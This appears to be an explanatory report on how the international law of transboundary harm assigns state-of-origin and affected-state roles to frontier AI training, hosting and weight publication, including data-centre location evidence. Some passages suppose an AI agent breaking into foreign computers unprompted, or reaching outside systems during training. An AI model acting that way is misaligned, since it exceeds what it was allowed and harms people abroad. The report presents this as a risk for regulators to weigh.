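# Identifying the State of Origin and the Affected States in Globally Distributed AI Development

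## The two roles in the law on transboundary harm, and why AI development strains them

The law on transboundary harm covers lawful activities that may seriously injure people, property or the environment in another country. It gives states two roles. The state of origin is the one where the dangerous activity takes place, or one that otherwise has authority or power over it. The affected state is the one at risk. Most of the duties are owed by the state of origin to the affected state, so a government cannot apply them until it knows which states hold which role.

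With ordinary industry, the state of origin and the affected state are easy to identify from a map. For example, a chemical factory may stand on a river that supplies drinking water to a town ten kilometres downstream, across a border. The upstream state is the state of origin because it issued the factory's permit and can send inspectors. The downstream state is the affected state because the town is in its territory.

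The cases that built the law followed this pattern. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a smelter in Canada had drifted into the US state of Washington. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not use its land, or let others use it, in a way that significantly injures another state, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes a later dispute that is even closer to the example of the factory on the river. It concerned pulp mills on the river that Uruguay shares with Argentina. Uruguay was the state of origin because the mills were on its territory, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice found that it had breached its duty to inform Argentina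 before authorising them.

### What the state of origin must do

The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that helps the UN General Assembly codify and develop international law. Under Article 3, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least minimise the risk of it. The Commission put prevention ahead of compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys.

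Lawyers call this standard due diligence. It concerns the state's conduct, so a government that regulated, inspected and enforced as it should has met its duty even if an accident happens. The International Law Commission described the care required as that of "a good Government" and made it proportional to the hazard. An ultrahazardous activity calls for much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than a merely risky one. The Commission expected more from rich states with developed administrations than from poor ones. It also expected governments to keep up with technology, which means that care that was reasonable in one decade may fall short in the next. When a private company runs the activity, the state must set up and apply a suitable regulatory framework, but it need not involve itself in operations. After pollution from the company Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss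 government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

Once the roles are clear, the state of origin must assess the risk, notify the affected state, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Either state may then call for consultations. The affected state has no veto, so if the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it takes the affected state's interests into account.

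### The definitions, and how far they bind

Article 2 of the 2001 articles defines the terms on which all of this depends.

- Harm means "harm caused to persons, property or the environment".
- Transboundary harm is harm in the territory of a state other than the state of origin, or in some other place under that state's jurisdiction or control, "whether or not the States concerned share a common border".
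- The state of origin is the state on whose territory the activities "are planned or are carried out", or which has jurisdiction or control over them in some other way.
- The "State likely to be affected", or affected state for short, is any state whose territory faces a risk of significant transboundary harm, or which has jurisdiction or control over another place that does.

Jurisdiction here means the authority that international law allows a state. Control means power that a state exercises in fact without such authority, as in a military occupation, not the ability to operate or switch off a computer. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. This matters for AI because many of the gravest fears about it concern low-probability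 disasters. The articles also require that the harm come through an activity's "physical consequences", and software does not obviously meet this condition.

These definitions apply whether or not the states share a border, but they assume that the two roles can be told apart. In its commentary, the International Law Commission admitted that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm, but wrote that it meant "to draw a line and clearly distinguish" the state that conducts the activity from the state that suffers the harm.

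The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) are not a treaty. The General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in 2007 and has since done little more than commend them to governments. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) contains the resolution its legal committee recommended that year. The resolution commends the articles "once again", invites comments on whether to turn them into a convention, and puts the subject back on the agenda of the session that opens in 2027. Some governments would rather leave the articles as they are. Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, praised them on behalf of the United States but asked states to regard them as "non-binding standards".

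The duty underlying the articles has a firmer legal basis. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law, which binds states without any treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court applied this duty to the global climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. It also said that due diligence can require risk assessment, notification and consultation.

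That opinion concerns the environment, but much of the harm that people fear from AI, such as intrusions into foreign computers, is not environmental. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties in the Commission's articles extend to such harm. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the articles, thinks these duties could progressively extend to cyberattacks. States have not agreed on this. As UNIDIR explains, a UN expert group wrote in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but framed this as a voluntary norm, and governments still differ over whether international law makes it binding. In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic. One of its members, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, suggested treating the prevention rule, with its threshold of significant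 harm and its impact assessments, as an elaboration of due diligence specific to environmental law. On that view, a state could owe diligence over a cyber risk without owing everything in the 2001 articles. An analysis in Just Security argues only that states "arguably" must take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents (AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of a task) in their territory.

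The 2001 definitions are the best available terms for distinguishing states of origin from affected states. The duty attached to them is certain for environmental harm but contested for other kinds of harm.

### How companies make and release frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Forrest's *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* quotes a 2023 definition under which a frontier model is a very capable model whose abilities might be enough "to pose severe risks to public safety".

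A company makes such a model by training it. Computers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the numbers inside it, called weights. They do this repeatedly, often for months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model and alter it. Engineers use "compute" to mean either computing capacity or the work done with it, and they count the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training at the frontier takes many thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres.

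The finished model reaches the public in one of two main ways. In hosted deployment, the developer or a partner cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

AI development involves a developer, which designs and trains the model; an operator, which runs the data centre or sells computing from it; and a chip supplier. The operator may be neither the developer nor a local firm. Three kinds of state are therefore involved: the headquarters state, where the developer is incorporated or run; the host state, where the data centre stands; and the supplier state, whose companies supply, or whose export rules govern, the chips or the equipment for making them. A developer in one country might rent machines in a second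 from an operator based in a third, use chips subject to the export rules of a fourth, and have customers in a hundred more.

The factory on the river keeps its danger in one place, in tanks that the state owning the riverbank can see. A model's weights can leave the data centre where the developer trained it within hours, and that data centre looks much like any other. The International Law Commission named the type of energy source and the distance to the border as signs by which a government might recognise a hazardous activity, but neither helps much with a training run. The Commission also supposed that an affected state might know best which areas near the border were vulnerable, but a model offered online has no border area.

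Different states may also hold the two things that due diligence needs, which UNIDIR describes as power over the source of the risk and awareness of the risk. With the factory, the upstream state has that power and can readily learn of the risk. With a model, the host state can enter the data centre and cut off its electricity but may not know what the machines are computing, while the people who understand the model's abilities work for a company in the headquarters state.

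The Bhopal gas disaster raised a version of this problem in the 1980s. The chemical plant was in India, but Union Carbide, a company headquartered in the United States, controlled and managed it. The victims were also in India, so this was not a case of transboundary harm. According to Pemmaraju, it nevertheless led developing countries to ask whether a state should answer for a plant on its soil if it had no real control over the risks and no means of knowing them. In 1989 the Commission's rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, proposed that a state of origin should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. He later shifted the burden to the state, which would have to produce evidence that it could not have known, but developing countries remained dissatisfied. The final definition of the state of origin contains no test of knowledge. What a state knew or should have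 known affects how much diligence it owed, so a state that hosts a data centre can be a state of origin even if it never asked what the centre was for.

The other role is no easier to assign. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that AI systems capable of causing harm will not stay within one jurisdiction. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the attribution of responsibility for cross-border AI harm is still poorly worked out. More generally, Oyarzábal wrote that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence may fit badly with problems that have no clear location.

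### What a wrong identification costs

Suppose a developer headquartered in one state does a large training run on machines in another. The host state believes the run is the headquarters state's responsibility because the developer is there, and the headquarters state believes the host is responsible because it has the machines. Both may be acting in good faith, but neither assesses the risk or tells anyone. The International Law Commission encouraged states outside the two roles to cooperate, but its articles do not oblige them to, so no third government has to fill the gap. A government that wrongly believes it has neither role will therefore also believe it has no obligations.

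Notice from the wrong state may be of little use. A state of origin has to pass on the technical information available to it, which comes mainly from its own assessment of the activity. If only the host state gives notice, that information may cover only building plans and power contracts, and not what the model can do. The six-month wait also serves no purpose if the waiting government has no say over the decision that creates the danger. It might delay a building permit while the developer trains the same model somewhere else.

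Mistakes about the affected states are, in principle, easier to repair. If the state of origin discovers only after the activity has begun that another country is at risk, it must notify that country as soon as it has had a reasonable time to work this out. Under Article 11 of the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, a state that has not been notified can also request notice from the state of origin if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it is at risk. In any consultations that follow, it can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary suspension. But it must send the request to the right government and include a documented explanation. Argentina could point to mills on the opposite bank, but a country that suspects danger from a model in training abroad may not know where the training is happening. Article 14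 also allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. The states most likely to go without notice are therefore also poorly placed to request it.

Avoiding these failures means answering six questions, roughly in this order, since the answer to each narrows the next:

1. Which activity is at issue: a training run, the release of a model, or a particular use of it?
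2. Where does that activity take place, and which companies carry it out?
3. Which states have a legal link to it through territory, jurisdiction or control?
4. If several states have such a link, which of them must act, and do they have to act together?
5. What changes when the developer releases the model, either as a hosted service or as open weights?
6. Which states are at risk, and if the answer is all of them, does the state of origin owe its duty to the international community as a whole?

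## Deciding which activity is being assessed

A state of origin has to assess and give notice of a particular activity, and "AI development" is too broad to count as one. A company developing a frontier model trains it, tests it and uses it in-house, and then offers it as a hosted service, publishes its weights, or does both. These activities can happen in different countries and years, and different people may decide on them. They also create different harm pathways, meaning specified routes from an AI activity to damage in another state, such as from an AI agent in a data centre to the computers of a foreign hospital.

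### Training, internal use, hosting and publication

The duty starts before the activity does, because the definition of the state of origin covers planned activities. The International Law Commission did not say when planning begins. A workable reading is that a developer has planned an activity once it has settled enough details for someone to assess the risk. On that reading, the four main activities compare as follows.

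| Activity | Who carries it out | When the developer has planned it | Main harm pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, on its own machines or an operator's | When it has fixed the rough size of the run and reserved the compute | A model practising tasks reaches outside computers; a thief copies the weights |
| Internal testing and use | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | When it schedules the tests or decides which staff will get access | An agent under test attacks a real system; an experiment that the model directs goes wrong |
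| Hosted deployment | The developer or a cloud partner runs the model, and customers direct it | When it decides to offer the service and arranges the machines | A customer uses the model for an attack; an agent does damage while working for a customer |
| Publication of weights | The developer uploads the files, and anyone may then run them | When it decides to publish, possibly before training starts | Strangers remove the safeguards and use the model as they like |

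A training run can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use the model. For much of the run, the model only processes stored data, but later developers often have it attempt tasks with working software, such as writing and running code, and adjust its weights according to the results. If these tasks are not properly isolated, the model may reach computers that belong to someone else. Developers also save copies of the weights during the run, and these become worth stealing before it ends.

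Internal use is also easy to overlook, because a company may let a new model work on the company's code and computers for months before the public hears of it. Domestic law may not cover such use. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts most research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

### Whether to assess them separately or together

The strongest reason to assess these activities separately is that each has its own location and decision-maker. The state that hosts a training run can inspect the data centre, but it may have no say when executives in another country decide to publish the weights. Neither government could tell from a single assessment of "AI development" which decision it was supposed to authorise.

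The Commission's reasoning also favours separation. It decided against attaching a list of hazardous activities to the 2001 articles because new technology would soon make the list out of date and because, outside a few fields such as nuclear power, the risk depends mainly on how, where and for what purpose someone carries out the activity. The same weights pose a very different risk on a public download site than on a guarded machine with no internet connection.

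But dividing a project into parts can hide its total risk. The International Law Commission measured risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm, and it excluded activities with only a very low probability of causing significant but not disastrous harm. Suppose each of the four activities has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing significant harm abroad. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent. The articles set no numerical threshold, but a government that saw four separate 3 per cent risks might dismiss them all.

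Some dangers also arise only from the combination of training and publication. Training gives a model the ability to find flaws in software, and publication gives strangers access to that ability. An assessor who considered each activity separately could miss the danger, because outsiders cannot use the model before it is published, and publication itself only involves copying a file.

A sensible compromise is to assess each decision separately but include in each assessment whatever the developer already plans to do next. If a company intends to publish a model's weights, the government that authorises the training run should consider publication too, while it can still impose conditions. This is legally difficult because the articles do not count every later event as a consequence of an earlier activity.

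### The condition of "physical consequences"

Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission adopted this condition to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm that a state's monetary, social or economic policies may cause abroad, as when one country's interest rates raise the cost of borrowing in another.

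The commentary describes the necessary link narrowly. The activity must have a physical quality of its own, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law", without an "intervening policy decision". The Commission's example was a stockpile of weapons. The danger that the shells' contents will explode by accident counts under the articles. The danger that the government will fire the shells at a neighbour does not, because storing them does not entail firing them.

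A trained model resembles the stockpile in that training it does not entail releasing it, so harm from a later decision to release it is hard to treat as a consequence of the training run. The compromise described above still works, because if the developer has already decided to release the model, the release is itself a planned activity. A government can then assess the release alongside the training without treating it as a consequence of the training.

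The comparison becomes harder once the model is in use. Four cases show how much depends on the details.

**An agent breaks into foreign computers unprompted.** Suppose an agent doing an authorised task in a data centre breaks into a computer in another country, although nobody told it to. No human choice to attack comes between the activity and the harm, so this is the closest AI equivalent of the accidental explosion. A sceptic could object that the danger lies in what the software does and not in any physical property of the machines, whereas the Commission was thinking of things like explosives and reservoirs. But software acts only through machines, which obey the laws of nature.

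The kind of damage also matters. An intrusion that stops the pumps at a waterworks causes obvious physical harm to people and property. If the agent only copies files, the injured state has a weaker case and would have to show a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards.

**A customer chooses to attack with a hosted model.** The physical link is the same here, since the machines that carry out the attack are in the data centre, but a person has decided to use them that way. On a strict reading, this is equivalent to the shell fired at the neighbour. The developer's ability to foresee the misuse does not change this, because governments can also foresee that someone will use stockpiled weapons.

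A narrower reading is possible. The Commission wrote of a "policy decision", and its example concerned a decision to go to war. A private customer's crime is not a policy decision in the ordinary sense, and may be one of the hazards of offering a powerful service to the public. The commentary does not settle the matter, so an affected state relying on the 2001 articles alone would have an arguable but insecure claim.

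When someone makes a pathogen with a model's help, the eventual harm is physical, but the model has contributed only information. A person still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen or let it escape. Even if it escapes by accident and nobody has chosen to cause the harm, the activity with the dangerous physical quality is the laboratory's. The state where the laboratory stands is the state of origin for that activity. The developer's own activity comes much closer to having that physical quality if the developer runs the experiments itself, for example by letting a model direct laboratory equipment during testing.

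**A model disrupts a foreign economy.** This is the case that Article 1 most clearly excludes. If companies abroad dismiss their clerks because a model is cheaper, the harm comes from hiring decisions, and no physical process connects it to the data centre. The Commission's explanation concerned state policies, but the condition in Article 1 also applies to private companies, which AI developers usually are. An agent that destroys a bank's records is different, even if the loss is financial, because the loss follows from an intrusion.

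### Duties outside the 2001 articles

Much of the harm that people fear from AI is not physical, or comes about through somebody's decision. The 2001 articles do not cover such harm, but they do not contain all the relevant law, so a government cannot infer from them alone that it has no duty to prevent it. The Commission limited its subject for convenience and did not find that states were free to ignore every other kind of harm.

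It is uncertain how much further customary law goes. According to Oyarzábal, several states argued in the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and applies even below the threshold of "significant" harm. He warned the Commission against reducing due diligence to what the 2001 articles already contain. The Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, Penelope Ridings, has asked whether the court allowed for the possibility of a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or left due diligence as a standard that applies only where another rule creates an obligation.

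Earlier authority supports the more cautious view. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case of 2007, the court declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaching international law, beyond the texts that apply to particular fields. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a meeting of officials and scholars at the think tank Chatham House, concludes that it is doubtful that states have a duty to prevent transboundary harm from every kind of hazardous activity.

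#### Due diligence over cyber operations

A different rule may be more useful for computer intrusions. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. This rule suits cases where a customer uses a hosted model to attack, because it covers wrongdoing by others and does not require physical consequences. Unlike the test of risk in the 2001 articles, it requires the state to know what is happening.

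According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, over 25 states consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, including Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. Support has since broadened, at least in Europe. In the *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the UN in July, the European Union and all its members included due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules of international law" that apply to cyberspace.

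Other governments have doubted that the duty is binding. In 2020 Argentina told a UN meeting that international law contained no obligation of due diligence in cybersecurity. Israel said the concept had not yet become a binding rule in this field, and New Zealand was not convinced that it had. The United Kingdom argued that states' description of the norm as non-binding was evidence against a customary rule. The United States, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states felt legally bound, to support a general obligation. Canada reserved its position in 2022, although *Due diligence*, an entry in a cyber-law guide from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, lists it among the states that describe the norm as voluntary. The guide itself treats the duty as binding.

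The disagreement is narrower in practice than in law. The United States accepts as a matter of policy that a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. South Africa said much the same in July 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). At that session Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including Brazil, Canada and Egypt, listed due diligence among the subjects whose concrete application still needs discussion.

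Even supporters of a binding duty disagree about what it requires. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland would hold a state responsible for what it should have known, while New Zealand would require actual knowledge. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, says that a state must stop harmful operations but need not prevent them or monitor for them. Some scholars argue instead for a continuing duty of vigilance. Governments have shown little support for general surveillance. UNIDIR notes that a UN expert group's 2021 report set out steps to detect and stop wrongful activity but did not require states to monitor everything on their networks.

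This limits what the cyber rule can add for AI. On the narrow view, a government must act when it learns that someone is using a hosted model to attack a foreign hospital, but it need not have examined the model before its release. Of the more than 25 states that support the rule, only Costa Rica and Norway linked it to the law on transboundary harm, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*. A state can therefore accept cyber due diligence and still deny that it must assess a training run or notify affected states about it.

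A further problem is that unprompted intrusions may have no wrongdoer in the usual sense. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* extends due diligence to harm from an agent's malfunction as well as from misuse. But it notes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

A single rule may not be necessary. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" assumption that states have either accepted one special duty for cyberspace or have no duty of care there. They instead describe a patchwork of protective obligations, and human rights law is one possible source of these.

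#### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They note that experts disagree about the probability but generally do not put it at zero. They then apply the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It says that where the possible harm is grave and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay. They combine this principle with the right to life, which already requires states to protect people from threats, and conclude that governments have a positive duty to reduce the extinction risk from AI.

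This argument avoids both difficulties with the 2001 articles because it depends on the threat to life, regardless of whether the danger has a physical source or somebody's decision comes between the activity and the harm. It could cover a pathogen that a terrorist designed with a model's help, if the threat were grave enough.

It also has weaknesses, however. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Their argument concerns extinction, so it offers little to a country whose companies lose money in an intrusion. A state also owes its human rights duties mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, and how far those duties protect people abroad is contested. That protection may be widening. Oyarzábal says that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations in other countries. Subedi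 (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, finds that the court's climate opinion clearly connected human rights with due diligence, but that opinion was not about AI.

The right to life is a plausible reason to regulate dangerous models, but a poor substitute for the procedures in the 2001 articles, because it does not by itself require one government to notify another about a planned training run.

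### When an activity becomes risky midway

A government cannot assess an activity only once, at the start of a project. The International Law Commission said that its articles apply to activities as people carry them out over time, and gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New scientific knowledge can also change the assessment by revealing a weakness that was there all along.

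A training run may begin with no sign that the model will be dangerous. If a test halfway through shows that the model can break into well-defended computers, continuing the run may involve a risk that starting it did not. A hosted service may also become hazardous when the developer connects the model to new tools or someone finds an easy way around its safeguards. The duty can apply even if the company has not begun a new activity.

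The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A developer's sincere belief that its model is safe therefore does not take the activity outside the articles. Later harm does not prove that there was a risk beforehand if no such observer could have been aware of it. With frontier AI, the best-informed people often work for the developer, so a government that never asks them may miss what it ought to have known.

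States must also look for hazardous activities, which the Commission described as a continuing obligation. For AI, it would make sense to repeat the inquiry before a large training run, when tests reveal an important new ability, before staff receive wide access, and before release. If a danger is discovered during hosted deployment, the developer can still restrict or withdraw the service. The developer cannot do this with published weights, and people in other states may begin new activities with their copies, so the assessment before publication is the last one that can prevent the release.

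## Finding out where a model is trained and who runs the machines

Once a government knows which activity it has to assess, it must find out where the activity takes place and which companies carry it out. Somebody usually knows this, but the records belong to several companies and public bodies, often in different countries, and few of the records are publicly available.

### Five facts to establish

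For a training run, the inquiry has five steps:

1. List the sites that do the computing and each site's share of the work.
2. Name the owner, the operator and the tenant of each site. The tenant is the customer who rents the machines, and is often the developer.
3. Find out where the staff who direct the run work.
4. Find out where the developer and its partners store the weights.
5. Trace who supplied the chips, and by what route.

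| Fact | Who holds the record | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and shares | The developer (training logs), the operator (job records), the electricity utility (meter readings) | Likely sites and their capacity, from satellite images and permits, but rarely the shares |
| Owner, operator and tenant | The companies (contracts), the host government (land and permit files) | Often the owner, sometimes the operator, and the tenant mainly when a company announces it |
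| Where staff direct the run | The developer (personnel files and access logs) | Likely offices, from job advertisements and the affiliations on research papers |
| Where the weights are | The developer, and the operator for copies on its machines | Very little, except that training sites probably hold copies |
| Chip supply | The chip designer, server makers and resellers, customs authorities | National totals from trade statistics, and occasionally a named importer |

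If the run has not started, the records are plans and contracts, which may change.

The shares in the first step need a common unit. The work a site does is roughly its number of chips, multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the time it spends on the run. Suppose one site uses 60,000 chips for 60 days and another uses 30,000 identical chips for 40 days, all at the same speed. The first contributes 3.6 million chip-days and the second 1.2 million, so they do 75 and 25 per cent of the work. Counting only the chips would give the second site a share of one third.

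In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) kept a record of this kind while training a small language model on three public supercomputers: Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. A coordinating program handed out blocks of training text and recorded which site completed each one. Of 2,045 blocks, Frontier completed 1,181 (58 per cent), LUMI 649 (32 per cent) and Snellius the remaining 215.

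These shares depended on how fast each machine worked and when it was available, so even a well-informed government could not have known beforehand how much of the run would take place in its territory. The coordinating program ran on a separate machine. A round-trip message between it and Snellius took 3 milliseconds, compared with 347 for Frontier, so it was probably in or near the Netherlands. The run may therefore have been coordinated from the country where the least computing took place, which is why the third step is separate from the first.

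### What outsiders can learn from images, permits and trade records

A government that cannot get the developer's records can still learn a good deal about the data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Companies also usually have to declare in local permit filings how many diesel generators they will install, because the generators pollute the air.

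The cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can use, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. Dividing this power by the amount each chip draws, plus an allowance for other equipment, gives the number of chips. If a site has 100 megawatts for computing and each chip draws one kilowatt, Epoch AI's usual allowance, which multiplies the chip's consumption by 1.74, gives about 57,000 chips. The group reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so even if the assumed chip type were right, the real number would probably be between 41,000 and 80,000.

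Some estimates are further off. Epoch AI once mistook the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for it. It noticed the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method misses other sites altogether. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external fans, and many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed.

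By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage of China is much thinner. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, only three of 86 sites were Chinese, because the group could not verify more from open sources. A country with no large site on this map may still have one.

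The main limitation is that a building's capacity does not show what its machines are computing. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because rental agreements are often secret. Electricity readings can help a little, since training uses power fairly steadily, while research and serving customers make demand fluctuate. A utility might therefore recognise that a large training run was under way without knowing who was running it.

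Trade records are useful for the fifth step. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but does not prove it, and neither figure identifies the data centre where a server ended up. US policymakers are considering technical checks on chip location, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Such checks could locate the hardware, but a regulator would still have to find out who was using it and for what.

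### Who operates data centres outside the United States

It can be hard to say which company is in charge of even a famous site. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) lists the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, under Crusoe, the company developing the site. Epoch AI calls it the "OpenAI-Oracle" facility, after the AI developer that uses it and the cloud company that supplies the computing. Both descriptions are reasonable, but someone who consulted only one could miss a company that holds relevant records. The 2026 paper lists the operator of another of the largest planned campuses, in Pennsylvania, as undisclosed.

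The broadest evidence on operators abroad comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), in which Richardson, Yi and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries other than the United States and found 775 in 123 of them. For each country, they asked an AI search tool a standard question, followed the links to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed the information by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

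The results depend heavily on whether one counts projects or money:

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| Same country as the site | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

(The first column does not add up to exactly 100 per cent because of rounding, and the zero stands for a very small share.) US companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but their projects were large. Among projects with a reported AI use, US companies ran 27 per cent of the projects and accounted for 56 per cent of the investment. A state that hosts an expensive AI data centre therefore has a good chance of hosting a US operator.

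However, the researchers found no operator for 53 per cent of the projects, many of which were still at the planning stage and may not have had one. If the unidentified operators resembled the known ones, the US share of investment would be about 75 per cent, but if they were all local companies, it would stay at 48 per cent. A search of public sources alone would therefore not have completed the second step of the inquiry for most of the projects.

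The study also used investment as a rough stand-in for compute, because few projects published their chip counts. Land and labour cost more in some countries than others, and a conventional data centre may cost as much as an AI site while holding few AI chips. The search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured projects with government backing or a lot of publicity. Chinese projects are almost certainly underrepresented. The data end before much of the recent construction boom, so they are better evidence that location and operator often differ than of how often they differ today.

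### How AI compute is spread among countries

Newer figures show that most AI computing happens in a few places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025. *AI climate trajectories* includes sites that companies plan to open by 2030 and finds 81 per cent of capacity in three countries and 93 per cent in ten.

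A very large training run therefore probably takes place in one of about ten states, and is more likely to be in the United States than in any other. But these percentages describe the world's stock of machines, so they cannot show where a particular company trained a particular model.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

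Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Identifying the chips' owner therefore often leads to a company that rents them out rather than to the developer, although that company's contracts should identify its customers.

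The supplier states are easier to identify, at least in broad terms. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project outside the United States for which they had chip data used US-designed chips. Because so many training runs depend on the same two supplier states, identifying those states does little to distinguish one run from another.

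### How developers split a run across several sites

A single training run can use several data centres at once. In the most common arrangement, called data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model. Each site computes how its share of a batch of training data would change the weights. The sites then combine their results and apply the same update to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. A government that knows the training sites therefore knows some of the places where the weights are, though backups may exist elsewhere.

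Sites that exchange results at every training step need very fast connections. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The network would need 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. However, each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an existing transatlantic cable. A run of that size that exchanged results at every step could therefore be spread across a land border far more easily than across an ocean.

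Newer methods exchange much less data. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a version that Google used to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, this version reduced the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. If it works as well for much larger models, distance will be less of an obstacle to running a single training job in several countries.

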